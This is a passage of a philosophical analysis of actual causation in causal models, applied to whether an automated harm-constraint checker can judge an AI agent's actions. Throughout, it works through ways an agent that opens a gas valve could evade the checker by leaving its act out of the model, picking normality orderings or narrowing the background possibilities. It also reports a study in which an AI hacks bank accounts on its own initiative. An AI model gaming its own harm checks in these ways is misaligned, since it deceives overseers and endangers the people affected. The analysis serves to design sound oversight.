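In the third row, the ordering serves to compare causes, not to exclude any. Each cause gets the grade of its most normal witness. Halpern and Hitchcock think this grading explains why people usually name only one cause when asked for the cause of something.

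This flexibility helps anyone who wants to describe a disagreement, but it is a danger under a harm constraint, as Halpern and Hitchcock themselves say. A modeller can make any claim that A caused B false by choosing an ordering on which the actual world is more normal than every witness. The agent in the storeroom can submit the full model, with correct equations and every position of the valve, and add that a morning with the worker in the room and the valve shut would be less normal than the morning that occurred. The checker then runs the complete test and reports that opening the valve was not a cause. No experiment with the valve can refute this ordering, because the ordering does not affect what would happen under any intervention. For a single event, the extra clause can remove a verdict of "cause" but never add one.

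They answer that people can defend and criticise an assignment of norms on rational grounds. A lawyer who used such an assignment to argue that her client did not cause the harm would have to give reasons for the assignment.

### When an act may count as background

Lawyers have long needed reasons for treating some factors as background. In *Causation in the Law*, the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that "the presence of oxygen caused the fire" makes sense only if there was some reason to regard the oxygen as abnormal. Oxygen is a mere condition of an ordinary house fire, but it might well be the cause of a fire in a sealed laboratory from which the staff try to exclude air. Hart and Honoré also observed that people looking for a cause prefer free and deliberate human acts. In some circumstances, the law treats a third party's deliberate, malicious act as an abnormal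 intervention that affects the assessment of causation.

The case of an electricity supplier shows why some distinction of this kind is necessary. Suppose every crime in a town relies on the supplier's power, and a burglar there opens a safe with an electric drill. Let E = 1 if the supplier delivers power, B = 1 if the burglar drills, and L = 1 if the owner loses her money, so that L = E ∧ B. The supply is a but-for cause of the loss, just as the valve was of the poisoning. If a harm constraint forbade the supplier to cause thefts, the supplier would breach it with every such burglary and could comply only by cutting off the town's power.

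The supplier therefore has a good case for putting its own act into the context, as the agent did with the valve. It can also keep E in the model and appeal to the normality ordering. The witness for the supply is a world with a burglar and no power, which is less normal than the actual world because power is normally on, so the supply is not a cause on the strict test. The witness for the burglary is a world with power and no burglar, which is more normal than the actual world, so the burglary is a cause. Hart and Honoré's point about voluntary acts also supports this verdict, because someone else freely chose to use the power for a theft.

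Little of this helps the agent in the storeroom. Nobody else's decision came between its act and the harm, and the gas poisoned the worker without anyone misusing it. The agent can argue only that it opens the valve every morning, just as the supplier delivers power every day. This argument has some force, since frequency counts towards normality.

The first of two ways to answer it is to ask whose habits matter. Halpern and Hitchcock mention a study by Sytsma and colleagues on whether causal judgments follow what is typical for the individual or for the individual's population. Opening a valve onto a worker may be typical of this agent, but it isn't typical of valve operators.

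The modeller can also take norms from outside the defendant's conduct, as the law often does. A seat belt that fell short of the legal standard for strength can count as a cause of a death in a crash, but if it met the standard and broke under extreme forces, people blame the circumstances of the accident. In contract law the norm comes from the terms of the contract, and in tort law it is often the conduct of a reasonable person. A pedestrian who jumps out of the way of a car and hurts a bystander is not liable, because a reasonable person would have jumped too.

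Some philosophers would rather do without such norms. Halpern and Hitchcock note that one can treat a system's state at some starting time as its default, so that only changes count as abnormal. If the model starts at eight o'clock with the valve shut, opening the valve is a departure from the default, however often the agent does it. But the modeller must still choose the starting time. An agent that starts its account at five past eight, with the gas already flowing, makes the open valve the default.

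The hardest cases fall between those of the supplier and the valve. If the police tell the supplier that thieves are running a cutting machine in a particular workshop and order it to disconnect the building, a world without power in that building becomes the more normal one. If the supplier ignores the order, its continued supply of power is a cause of the next theft, even though the equation has not changed.

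### What people count as a cause

Halpern and Hitchcock cite experiments in which norms affected judgments of this kind, though they report only the direction of the effects, not their size. Kahneman and Tversky told participants about a Mr Jones who usually left work at 5:30, occasionally left early, and had an accident on the way home. His usual behaviour affected which alternatives participants considered when they thought about the causes of the accident. Knobe and Fraser described a department that allowed administrative assistants, but not professors, to take pens from the office. Participants were more likely to say that a professor who took a pen had caused a problem than to say that an assistant who took one had.

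Moral views have similar effects. Fiery Cushman, Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found that people who disagreed about abortion also disagreed about how abnormal it was to take insufficient care of a fetus, which can lead them to name different causes of a miscarriage. Mark Alicke found that people more readily say that someone caused a bad outcome if they think badly of that person. That influence looks more like a bias than a good reason for the judgment. Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately leave open which of the factors that influence causal judgments should do so.

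Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people judge a human and an AI system that both contribute to a harm. They note that earlier experiments had confirmed Hart and Honoré's observation about deliberate acts. In their own experiments, adults in Britain and the United States read a story about the hacking of bank accounts and rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused it. In the first experiment's story, a user told an AI system to make money, and the system decided by itself to hack the accounts. The 50 participants gave the system an average rating of 80 and the user 42.

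Two further experiments changed who decided what. The average causal ratings, rounded, were:

| Story | Human | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The human orders the hacking and the AI carries it out | 82 | 62 |
| The human asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| The AI orders the hacking and the human carries it out | 83 | 57 |
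| The AI asks for money and the human decides to hack | 92 | 25 |

The paper's group sizes do not quite add up, and some averages differ by a point or two between its text and its tables, so small differences mean little. The large differences fit Hart and Honoré's view fairly well. When the AI chose the crime, the user's rating was 31 points lower than when the user had ordered it. But it was still about 50, so participants did not treat the user as a mere condition. In the first story the AI carried out the theft and still got a lower rating than the user, so being last in the chain did not decide the ratings either.

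Participants also rated an AI lower than a human for the same contribution. For hacking the accounts on instruction, a human got 83 and an AI got 62. Carro and Lagnado think this may be because people see a human as freer to refuse. The result gives some support to an AI that counts its own obedience as background, but a rating of 62 suggests that participants were far from treating the AI's action as a background condition like oxygen.

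Another of their experiments bears on the choice of variables. It divided the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. In the story where the user only asked for money, the planner was rated 69 and the tool 78, close to the 80 for the undivided system. The user's rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. Carro and Lagnado report a similar drop for the user when they added a developer who had skipped security tests, though their results paragraph for that experiment repeats the text for another one. Ordinary causal judgments evidently also depend on how many parties a description contains. An agent that wants to look like a minor cause to a jury, as well as to a checker, can describe the other contributors in more detail.

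### An agent without an opponent

The main objection to this view is that an agent checking its own conduct has nobody to challenge its model. Halpern and Pearl have in mind a debate, as in court, where the driver's lawyer can safely leave the drinking out of his model because the other lawyer will bring it in. An agent checking itself chooses the variables, the context and the ordering, and then also decides whether it has defended them well enough.

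Halpern's account of how modellers justify their variables makes the difficulty worse. He says that a modeller must ultimately justify them by how well they capture the intent of the story, and that the story makes some variables explicit. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks in the story, the model needs variables for the throws. Philosophers get their stories from each other, but an agent checking its own actions usually writes the story too. If its report begins "a worker entered a storeroom that contained gas", the model without the valve captures the report perfectly. The agent may write such a report honestly, because it may think of the open valve as part of how the place normally works. The experiments suggest that people's own values affect what they think of as normal.

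The best reply is that defending a model means giving reasons to somebody who can reject them. On this reading, a verdict that nobody has had the chance to contest is provisional. The lack of an opponent is then a fault in the procedure, not in the definition, and it can be corrected. The agent can publish its model with its reasons, and the worker, his employer or an inspector can submit a rival model.

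This reply is stronger than it may look, because causes remain causes when variables are added, so such an argument can end. Once an opponent has produced a correct model in which the opening of the valve is a cause by itself under the modified definition, the agent cannot undo the verdict by refining the model. The agent can still contest the normality ordering, but it must then argue openly that a shut valve would have been abnormal, against whatever rules the site has written down.

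The reply works best after the event. Halpern and Pearl describe actual causation as a retrospective notion, suited to asking whether X = x caused an outcome once all the relevant information is available. A court can take two years to examine a crash, but an agent that consults a harm constraint to decide whether to open a valve needs its answer before the worker breathes the gas, when no one has seen its model. Others could agree in advance on what the agent may treat as background, for example that a supplier may take its ordinary service for granted unless it has received an order to disconnect. But that would take part of the choice away from the modeller.

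## The view that only some models are fit to give a verdict

Many philosophers who analyse causation with causal models would restrict the choice of model much more. They hold that a verdict counts only if it comes from an apt model, meaning one fit to represent the situation, and that we can state in advance what makes a model apt. If an agent submits a model without the valve, the model then has to meet those conditions even if nobody challenges it.

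McDonald (2022), in *Actual Causation*, divides a model-based account of causation into two parts: a recipe for reading causes off a model, such as the Halpern–Pearl definitions, and a rule about which models the recipe applies to. Philosophers have worked mostly on the recipe and have tested it on models that seemed natural. McDonald suspects that these models seem natural because they match what people already know about the causes. If so, no one can learn much about causation from them until someone has independently explained what makes them apt.

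An account also has to settle how many apt models must agree. The usual practice, which McDonald follows in *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, is to count one event as a cause of another if it is a cause in at least one apt model. The agent in the storeroom therefore gains nothing by leaving out the valve, because opening it is a cause in the full model, which is also apt. Hall instead requires the verdict to hold in every apt model, so a single apt model in which the agent's act is not a cause is enough to clear the agent. The conditions for aptness must therefore exclude models that falsely accuse the agent under the usual practice, and models that falsely clear the agent under Hall's rule. A checker that receives only the agent's model cannot consult the others, so it needs protection from both errors.

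### Accuracy and the choice of values

Everyone in this debate agrees that an apt model must at least be accurate, meaning that it implies only true things about the situation. McDonald's definition requires that the exogenous variables have their actual values, that the equations imply only true statements about what would have happened otherwise, and that the variables meet certain rules. In her example, Kenny drops a lit match on dry kindling and starts a forest fire. A model with variables for the match (lit or dead), the kindling (dry or wet) and the fire is accurate if the match was lit, the kindling was dry, and there would have been no fire with a dead match or wet kindling.

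McDonald allows interventions on exogenous variables, so Kenny's match can be a cause even though nothing in the model determines it. In her formalism, the agent therefore cannot hide the valve by moving it into the context, because UA = 1 would still be a cause in the model with H = UA ∧ W. To hide it, the agent has to drop the valve from the model and write H = W, so that the poisoning occurs if and only if the worker is present.

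The rules for variables come from several authors, including Pearl, Woodward and Hitchcock. The values of a variable must be mutually exclusive, so that it never has two at once, and exhaustive, so that it always has one. The variable K, which recorded only whether Suzy's rock or Billy's hit the bottle, broke both rules. A valve variable without the value "shut" seems to break the second rule. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, asks how wide a variable's range must be, for example whether a variable for the colour of a bell pepper must cover the whole visible spectrum or only the colours that peppers come in.

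Different variables must also represent distinct things. This rules out the logical relations that Halpern and Hitchcock exclude, as well as other connections, such as the one between a whole table being wooden and its left half being wooden. Philosophers disagree about which connections to exclude. Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, list logical and metaphysical relations, while Woodward's list includes relations of definition, mathematics, and part to whole. Woodward also proposes a related test, which requires that each variable can be set to any of its values whatever values the others have.

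### Serious possibilities and natural properties

Hitchcock, Woodward, and Blanchard and Schaffer also want an apt model to represent only serious possibilities, because of the problem with omissions that arose in the case of the 99 hospital doctors. If it was never a serious possibility that the Queen would water a stranger's plants, no apt model can represent her watering them, and her failure to do so does not count as a cause of their death.

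It is hard to say what counts as a serious possibility. McDonald points out that if the answer depends on human interests, then so does actual causation. Anyone who thinks that causes exist independently of minds and language therefore needs a criterion that is also independent of them. Hitchcock has less need of such a criterion, because he is a realist only about the underlying causal structure. An agent accused of causing harm could use the condition to defend itself, by claiming that leaving the valve shut was never a serious possibility.

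Blanchard and Schaffer, like Menzies and Fenton-Glynn, also require a variable's values to represent intrinsic properties, which concern the thing itself and not its relations to other things. Without this requirement, a modeller could give somebody alive today the property of "being such that Socrates died in Athens in 399 BC". Plato's grief would depend on that property, so a person born more than two thousand years later would have helped to cause it.

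McDonald thinks that a strict ban on extrinsic properties goes too far. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow, and being a widow might have saddened her even if she cared little for him. Widowhood is a relational property, but it can surely have effects. One could instead ban only purely extrinsic properties, or require natural properties and so exclude gerrymandered combinations. The agreement between valve and lamp in Hall's recoding looks like such a combination. But McDonald observes that looser requirements are also vaguer.

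### Essential structure

Even an accurate model can give the wrong verdict. In the bodyguard story, the equation S = A ∨ B, where A = 1 means that the assassin left out the poison, has the same form as the equation for two rocks that strike the bottle at once. An account of causation that relies on the equations alone must therefore give the same verdict on the antidote as on Billy's throw. Philosophers call such pairs of situations structural isomorphs.

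Halpern and Hitchcock separate the two cases with a normality ordering. McDonald gives reasons to avoid this in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*. There are many kinds of norm, and a theory would have to say which ones matter and how to weigh them when they conflict. If the rules about who may take pens from an office help to determine what causes what, causation is no longer independent of us. She also cites Blanchard and Schaffer's argument that adding norms to the account makes it psychologically implausible.

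Blanchard and Schaffer propose instead that a model must include "enough events to capture the essential structure of the situation being modelled", an idea that goes back to Hitchcock. The model of the coffee leaves out whether the antidote neutralises any poison. With a variable N for this, the equations are:

- N = ¬A ∧ B
- S = A ∨ N

No poison went into the coffee, so A = 1 and N = 0. The equations now have the same form as those for the story in which Suzy's rock arrives first, with the assassin's restraint in place of Suzy's throw and the antidote in place of Billy's. So the antidote is not a cause of the victim's survival under the updated definition, or part of a cause under the modified definition.

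The verdict is right, but McDonald objects that the demand does not specify which structure is essential, so modellers have to rely on their existing opinions about the causes. An agent that thinks of its open valve as part of the room could believe it had met the demand. Blanchard and Schaffer concede that "don't use impoverished models" is vague and still needs a proper constraint behind it.

### Explicit partial mediation

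McDonald's replacement distinguishes two ways in which a variable can mediate between two others. Suppose only Suzy throws, and a modeller adds a variable for whether her rock hits the window. The hit depends on the throw, the shattering depends on the hit, and the throw drops out of the equation for the shattering, so the hit fully mediates between the throw and the shattering. In the coffee story, N depends on A, but A stays in the equation for S alongside N, so N only partially mediates between A and S.

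A model may leave out variables that fully mediate between a cause and its effect, and it cannot include them all because there are countless steps between the two. Partially mediating variables matter because an effect may depend on a cause only if one holds fixed something else that also depends on the cause. Under definitions of actual causation, one identifies causes by holding such things fixed, which is possible only if the model has variables for them.

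The condition is that a model must represent an event if a variable for that event would partially mediate between two of the model's variables and the model would still be accurate with that variable added. McDonald called this condition explicit partial mediation in her dissertation and later renamed it Evident Mediation.

The condition rules out the agent's model of the storeroom, which leaves out the timer's valve T. T depends on the agent's valve A, and the full equation for the poisoning, H = A ∨ T, includes both. T therefore partially mediates the effect of A on H, so an apt model must include it, and in such a model the agent's act is a cause. McDonald discusses a case of the same form, in which Billy stands by and would have thrown if Suzy had not.

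The condition may also help with Halpern's endless sequence of models. In M2, the added variable Y1 copies X1, and the equation for B contains both, so Y1 partially mediates between X1 and B. If M2 is accurate, M1 is therefore not apt. But M2 can leave out X2, because X2 does not depend on any variable in M2. If the later pairs follow the same pattern, only the models in which A = 1 is not a cause meet the condition. This fits McDonald's suspicion that her condition makes a separate stability requirement unnecessary, though she leaves a full discussion for later.

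One worry is that the condition requires far too much, since a cue ball sinks the eight ball only if nothing blocks it, it does not explode, and so on. McDonald replies that if nothing present could block the ball, whether it is blocked does not depend on whether the player strikes, so a variable for blocking would not be a mediator. The model must represent the blocking only if it already has a variable for a possible obstacle.

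It is harder to say how anyone can know that a partially mediating variable is missing. McDonald suggests looking for an obvious omission and checking whether the model's verdicts match ordinary intuitions. She regards this as a difficulty for people trying to discover causes, not for a theory of what causation is. But a checker's job is to discover causes. It has no intuitions to consult, and if it borrows somebody else's, the model can no longer be used to correct them. McDonald answers that anyone who rejects a verdict has the burden of producing the missing variable.

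The condition also does not require the agent to include its own valve in the model with H = W, because the valve's position does not depend on whether the worker is in the room and so does not mediate between his presence and the poisoning. McDonald notes that mere background conditions never qualify. The objection to H = W must therefore be that it is inaccurate.

### Accuracy relative to what could have happened

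McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* that whether a model is accurate depends on which possibilities one admits, as well as on the model, the interpretation of its variables and the situation. In McDonald's example, two lamps share a switch. One is on when the switch is up, and the other when it is down. They cannot be on together because there is only one piece of copper wire to complete a circuit. If one holds that fact about the wire fixed, a model must represent the lamps with one variable. If one admits that there could have been more wire, both lamps could have been on, and they need two variables. Each choice of variables follows the rules relative to one set of possibilities and breaks them relative to the other.

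The truth of an equation can depend on the same thing. Alice, a pigeon, pecks only at scarlet things. She lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips, and she pecks at a scarlet one. Suppose that, in our model, she pecks if and only if the chip is red. The model is accurate if we hold the factory's output fixed, because every red chip in the yard is scarlet, but inaccurate if the chip could have been any colour, because Alice would have ignored other shades of red.

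McDonald calls such a set of background possibilities a modal profile. It is formed by holding some facts about a situation fixed and letting others vary.

The agent's equation H = W has the same structure as the equation for Alice. It implies that the worker would not be poisoned if he were elsewhere, which is true whatever the valve does. It also implies that he would be poisoned if he were in the room. That is true if one holds the open valve fixed, and false if the agent might have left the valve shut. The three-position valve gives a further case:

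| Positions that the valve could have had | Is H = W accurate? | Did opening the valve fully cause the poisoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open only | Yes | No variable can represent the opening |
| Fully or half open | Yes | No |
| Fully open, half open or shut | No | Yes |

The first row has no verdict because McDonald's formalism, like most, requires every variable to have at least two values, and here only one is available. In the second row, the range is exhaustive even without "shut". The agent and an inspector can thus agree about everything that happened and about how gas poisons people, but still disagree about whether the model is accurate, because they disagree about which possibilities to admit.

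McDonald treats the railway switch in the same way. If there could have been only one train, whether it is on the left track is not distinct from whether it is on the right, so the two tracks cannot have separate variables and throwing the switch does not cause the train to arrive. If there could have been a second train, the tracks can have separate variables and throwing the switch is a cause. An agent could try the same argument with the timer. If the timer could not have failed, the valves could not both have been shut at once, so they are not distinct and explicit partial mediation no longer requires a variable for the timer. To resist this argument, the inspector would have to insist that timers sometimes fail.

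### Causation relative to background possibilities

This relativity is a problem for the usual practice of counting something as a cause if at least one apt model makes it one. Nothing so far restricts the sets of possibilities, so an apt model can use a very odd set. McDonald adapts an example from Carolina Sartorio. The Queen asks the Prince of Wales to water her plant, but he eats biscuits instead, and the plant wilts. The greenhouse is unlocked only from 12:00 to 12:15. The tearoom, at least twenty minutes' walk away, has biscuits only during the same period. If we hold the lock and the layout of the palace fixed, he could only do one or the other. A model with the values "eats biscuits" and "waters the plant" is then accurate, and on that model eating biscuits caused the wilting. If the biscuits gave him a stomach ache, a similar model makes his failure to water the plant a cause of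 the ache.

McDonald concludes that actual causation itself is relative to a set of background possibilities. Eating biscuits caused the wilting given the lock and the layout, but not given that he could have eaten biscuits and watered the plant too. Simply saying that eating biscuits caused the wilting seems wrong because it does not specify the possibilities. Gallow (2016), in *A Theory of Structural Determination*, had proposed that the dependence equations represent is relative in a related way. On his account, some variables determine another if their values suffice for its value within a certain region of the space of possibilities.

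McDonald still calls herself a realist because, once someone has fixed the possibilities, what causes what is not up to anybody. But she holds that no single set of possibilities is the correct one, so she gives up the ordinary idea that causation is objective in the sense of having one right structure. On her view, people choose which of many real structures to attend to.

She expects everyday speakers to prefer causal claims that hold relative to facts common in everyday surroundings, because people can use such claims without carefully tracking background conditions. That preference counts against H = W, which would mislead anyone who entered a storeroom where the valve was shut. But it is only a preference, and an agent whose valve opens every morning can reply that an open valve is the common condition in its surroundings. A harm constraint written for a relativist would have to specify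 the possibilities itself, for instance by requiring that they include every act available to the agent.

### Replies to relativism

Some will object that the relativity arises only because models are small, and that a complete model of everything that could have happened would be accurate without qualification. McDonald answers with an argument by Hausman, Stern and Weinberger that no such model is possible. In some physical systems, a change in the starting conditions changes the causal structure, and a single model cannot represent both structures.

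A defender of serious possibilities can instead exclude the odd sets. If the Prince could obviously have both watered the plant and eaten biscuits, no apt model may treat these as the only two alternatives, and causation need not be relative to anything. This reply is attractive in the valve case, since an agent that controls a valve can normally leave it shut, and few people would call that possibility far-fetched. But it still needs a criterion of seriousness for less obvious cases, such as an agent whose instructions or design make one option very unlikely.

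Another response is to develop a better theory of the things that causal claims relate. McDonald grants that a precise account of events might settle which alternatives an event has. If an act must be something the agent could have refrained from, every correct model of opening the valve must include the possibility that it stays shut. But she doubts that facts about the situation can settle everything, because a choice of variables can exclude possibilities, as in Halpern and Hitchcock's example of Jones's 80th birthday.

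One could also accept the odd verdicts as true but misleading. On this reply, eating biscuits really did cause the plant to wilt, and people balk at the claim only because they imagine a more ordinary palace. McDonald answers that the bare verdict omits crucial information about which possibilities are in place. For a harm constraint, the advantage of this reply is that an agent can never escape by choosing a narrow set of possibilities, because its action will count as a cause of the harm in some other apt model. But almost everyone will then count as a cause of some harm, including the electricity supplier whose power the burglar used.

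### Which conditions have an agreed statement

McDonald's survey finds universal agreement only on accuracy and the three rules for variables, and even these are incomplete. Accuracy requires the relations that the equations represent to be real, but some authors take them to be counterfactual dependencies, others take them to be lawlike regularities, and others treat causal influence as basic.

| Condition | Accepted? | Exact statement? |
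|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | By everyone | In outline, with no agreement on what equations represent |
| Exclusive and exhaustive values | By everyone | Yes, once one has specified what is possible |
| Distinct variables | By everyone | No agreement on which relations to exclude |
| Serious possibilities | Disputed | No agreed criterion |
| Intrinsic or natural properties | Disputed | Strict versions exclude too much, and loose ones are vague |
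| Enough events for the essential structure | Disputed | No |
| Explicit partial mediation | McDonald's own proposal | Yes, given a definition of accuracy |
| Stability when variables are added | Disputed | Several versions |

Some philosophers doubt that a full list of exact conditions for aptness will ever exist. Hitchcock has called aptness "more a matter of art than science", and Woodward offers heuristics that allow exceptions. McDonald thinks it is too early to give up on finding such a list. Heuristics also don't suit an automatic checker well, because it can only apply conditions that somebody has spelled out. The one condition in the table that is both exact and new does not require the agent to mention its valve.

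## The view that a verdict should not depend on the choice of model

If every correct model gave the same verdict, it would matter much less that philosophers disagree about which models are fit to use. An agent could then use any correct model of the storeroom and reach the same verdict.

### Letting exogenous variables be causes

The simplest change is to drop the rule that only endogenous variables can be causes. Hitchcock does without it when he counts an exogenous throw as a cause, and McDonald does without it too. Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, a draft of a theory he later published, defines interventions so that they apply to exogenous variables as well. To set an endogenous variable, one deletes its equation, makes the variable exogenous and assigns it the chosen value. To set an exogenous variable, one only changes its assigned value. Once exogenous variables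 can be causes, the opening of the valve is a but-for cause in the reduced model of the storeroom.

Halpern and Pearl keep oxygen and the 99 idle doctors off the list of causes by placing them in the context, which they don't allow to be a cause. Without that ban, everything in the context on which the harm depends would count as a cause. Some exogenous variables also don't represent any one person's act. Halpern and Pass model the rock-throwing story with a single exogenous variable that has four values, one for each combination of throws. Without the ban, the value on which both children throw would be a but-for cause of the shattering, and that verdict does not distinguish Suzy from Billy.

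The change also does not stop the agent from deleting the variable. Gallow removes an exogenous variable by replacing it with its actual value wherever it appears. The valve was open, so H = A ∧ W becomes H = 1 ∧ W, which simplifies to H = W. People do the same with oxygen when they say that a match lights if somebody strikes it. Gallow holds that this model of the match is correct as long as oxygen is present, and by the same reasoning H = W is correct as long as the valve is open.

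### A cause in some model, or in every model

Philosophers who consult several models usually count an event as a cause if it is one in some apt model, whereas Hall requires it to be one in every apt model. Opening the valve is a cause in the full model but not in the one where the valve can only be fully or half open. So the agent has breached the harm constraint under the usual rule. Under Hall's rule it has not, unless some condition of aptness excludes the second model. Hall's rule must also be limited to models that have a variable for the act. Otherwise the model H = W would count against the verdict, and hardly anything would be a cause, since almost every event is left out of some correct model.

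The results vary more for the three doses, any two of which are lethal. The table uses the modified definition. In its last model, the equation for the death is H = 1 if D1 + 2U ≥ 2, so the context includes the second and third doses.

| Model | First dose | Third dose | Decision to give the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three doses | Part of a cause | Part of a cause | No variable |
| Three doses and the decision | Part of a cause | Part of a cause | A cause |
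| Three doses, with the patient dying after the second | A cause | Not part of a cause | No variable |
| First dose only | Not a cause | No variable | No variable |
| Verdict if one model is enough | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Verdict if all models with the event must agree | No breach | No breach | Breach |

The decision passes the stricter test because it is a but-for cause. In a model whose only endogenous variables are the act and the harm, there is nothing else to hold fixed, so the act is a cause only if it is a but-for cause. Adding variables never stops a but-for cause from being a cause. If the two-variable model counts as apt, an act is therefore a cause in every model exactly when it is a but-for cause. The rule then implies that Suzy did not break the bottle, and it excludes the kind of cause that Halpern and Pearl wrote their definitions to capture.

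The lenient rule errs in the other direction, because one model in which the agent is a cause is enough for a breach. Hall's model of the railway switch has a separate variable for each track, and in it throwing the switch is a cause of the train's arrival. If a man is lying on the line beyond the point where the tracks rejoin, the same equations make the engineer a cause of his death, although the train would have reached him by either track.

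Both rules also greatly increase the computation needed. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete. One can quickly check whether a proposed set of variables to freeze works, but nobody knows a method that finds such a set quickly in every case. In practice, SAT solvers handle one large model well. But if a modeller could include or leave out each of 30 variables, there are 2³⁰ models to check, a little over a billion.

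Under the modified definition, a checker can skip most of the models when one large model is a conservative extension of all the others. A single event that is a cause in any of these models is also a cause in the largest, so the checker can test only the largest model for the lenient rule and only the smallest for the stricter rule. The shortcut fails for parts of causes, as in the case of the third dose. It also requires someone to have built the largest model, and the checker has only the model the agent submitted.

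### Removing variables that ought not to matter

Gallow wants a theory under which one correct model is enough. He calls his requirement Model Invariance: if two correct models both contain the variables C and E, then C's value caused E's value in one of them if and only if it did so in the other. Two further principles settle when a correct model stays correct after one removes a variable:

- Exogenous Reduction: one may replace an exogenous variable with its actual value, provided that every remaining equation can still produce each value of its variable.
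- Endogenous Reduction: one may replace an endogenous variable with the right-hand side of its equation, under the same proviso, if it depends on only one variable, affects at most one, and is the only direct link between the two.

The second principle allows a model of a room light to go straight from the switch to the light and leave out the current and the filament. The proviso excludes the equation H = 1, which the agent used to hide the storeroom's timer, because that equation can never give H the value 0.

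These principles conflict with the Halpern–Pearl definitions. To see why, take the timer that opens a second valve if the agent's valve stays shut, and add a variable G for gas from the agent's valve:

- G = A
- T = ¬A
- H = G ∨ T

The agent opens its valve, so A = G = H = 1 and T = 0. As before, freezing T at 0 makes the act a cause under all three definitions. But T depends only on A and affects only H, and A does not appear in the equation for H, so Endogenous Reduction lets us remove T. This leaves H = G ∨ ¬A, which meets the proviso because it gives 0 when G = 0 and A = 1. In the smaller model, setting A to 0 makes H = 1 whatever value G has, so the agent's act is neither a cause nor part of one under any of the definitions.

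Gallow (2017), in *A Model-Invariant Theory of Singular Causation*, presents this kind of conflict as a problem for most theories that use causal models, since most of them test whether the effect depends on the cause while other variables stay fixed. One of his examples has the same structure as this story, which he takes from earlier literature. A boulder breaks loose above a hiker, who sees it coming, jumps aside and survives. If we hold fixed that the boulder is heading for him but suppose that it never broke loose, he has no reason to jump and it hits him. The boulder's breaking loose therefore counts as a cause of his survival, but it no longer counts as one if we remove the variable for the boulder's approach.

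Most people would accept the larger model's verdict about the timer and the smaller model's verdict about the boulder. A checker therefore can't solve the problem by always choosing the larger model or always choosing the smaller one.

### Causes that pass on a departure from the default

Gallow adds to each model a list of which values are defaults and which are deviant, meaning departures from the defaults. For a neuron, resting is the default and firing is deviant. People normally stay alive unless something happens to them, so survival is also a default.

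He also distinguishes two kinds of dependence. E depends globally on C if E changes when one changes C and solves the whole model again. E depends locally on C if E changes when one changes C in E's own equation and leaves the other inputs at their actual values. Local dependence is enough for a step from one variable to the next if both values are deviant and the alternatives to them are defaults. Otherwise the dependence has to be global. C caused E if a path of arrows leads from C to E that meets these conditions:

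- Each value depends on the one before it, and the alternative considered for a variable is the same at both steps in which it figures.
- The first and last values are deviant, and their alternatives are defaults.
- If a variable on the path also influences a later one by another route, and that route makes a difference, both of these values are deviant and have defaults as their alternatives.

Requiring the alternatives to match handles cases like the following. A dog bites a man's right hand, so he hails a taxi with his left, and the taxi stops. The bite made him use his left hand instead of his right, but the taxi stopped because he hailed it instead of not hailing it at all. These alternatives don't match, so the bite did not cause the taxi to stop. The condition on the first and last values handles the case of a smoker who gets cancer, has chemotherapy and survives. His survival is a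 default value, so the smoking did not cause it.

In the timer story, opening the valve and poisoning the worker are deviant. With T in the model, G depends on A, and H depends locally on G because T is 0. Without T, the equation is H = G ∨ ¬A. Setting G to 0 while leaving A at 1 gives H = 0, so H still depends locally on G. The agent therefore caused the poisoning in both models. The boulder did not cause the hiker's survival in either model, because survival is a default and he would also have survived if the boulder had stayed put.

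Gallow arrives at these conditions by weakening a simpler relation, production, which is an unbroken chain of deviant values. People agree most readily about causation where there is production, but whether there is production depends on the model. Let J = 1 if the agent jams a safety shut-off, S = 1 if the shut-off closes the gas pipe, and H = 1 if the gas poisons the worker, with S = ¬J and H = ¬S. When the agent jams the shut-off, S takes its default value, 0, which breaks the chain, so the jamming does not produce the poisoning. If we remove S, we get H = J, and the jamming does produce the poisoning. Under the weakened conditions, the jamming causes the poisoning in both models. *A model-invariant theory of causation* (Gallow 2021), the published version, accordingly suggests that a cause is something that transmits deviant behaviour to its effect.

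One objection is that people's judgments do vary with the model, and perhaps should. Gallow expects less agreement about cases like the jammed shut-off, and Carro and Lagnado's participants rated the user as less of a cause when the story divided the AI in two. In reply, Gallow cites Schaffer's argument that even in an ordinary shooting, a close look at the steps between trigger and target can turn up one event that prevents another from preventing a third. Few people would excuse the gunman for that, and Gallow concludes that blame need not depend on such discoveries. Whatever its merits as an account of how people talk, this reply suits a harm constraint, which should not excuse an agent because its victim died by way of a disabled safeguard.

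### Joint causes

Gallow also discusses a vote in which three legislators all support a pay rise that needs two votes. The equations are the same as for the three doses. No vote is a cause by itself, but any two are jointly a cause, as under the modified definition. He leaves open whether each vote is then a cause in its own right, though he is inclined to say no.

Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, regard Gallow's published theory as the strongest competitor to their own. They find it troubling if Suzy and Billy, whose rocks hit a window together, count as causes only jointly. Each could then truthfully deny in court having caused the damage, although both should answer for it. A harm constraint avoids this if it covers every member of a joint cause, but Gallow's guarantee of invariance does not extend that far.

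Take the morning when a cracked pipe also lets in enough gas to poison the worker. With C = 1 for the crack, H = A ∨ C, and the opening and the crack are jointly a cause. If the agent tries to remove C, the equation becomes H = 1 and the proviso forbids it. Gallow's reason for the proviso is that a constant equation would falsely imply that the effect does not depend on the remaining variable at all. But the agent can first add a variable for whether the worker is in the room, which gives

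H = (A ∨ C) ∧ W.

Removing C now leaves H = W, which still produces both values, so the proviso allows the removal. But the new equation implies that the valve makes no difference, which is the fault the proviso was supposed to prevent. The valve is part of a cause in the larger model but not in the smaller one. This does not contradict Gallow's proof, which assumes that the removed variable is not part of the joint cause.

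### Choices that remain with the modeller

Even for a single cause, the guarantee applies only to models that contain both the cause and the effect. It covers a verdict about the valve if the valve is in the model, but Exogenous Reduction also permits the agent to remove the valve from the model.

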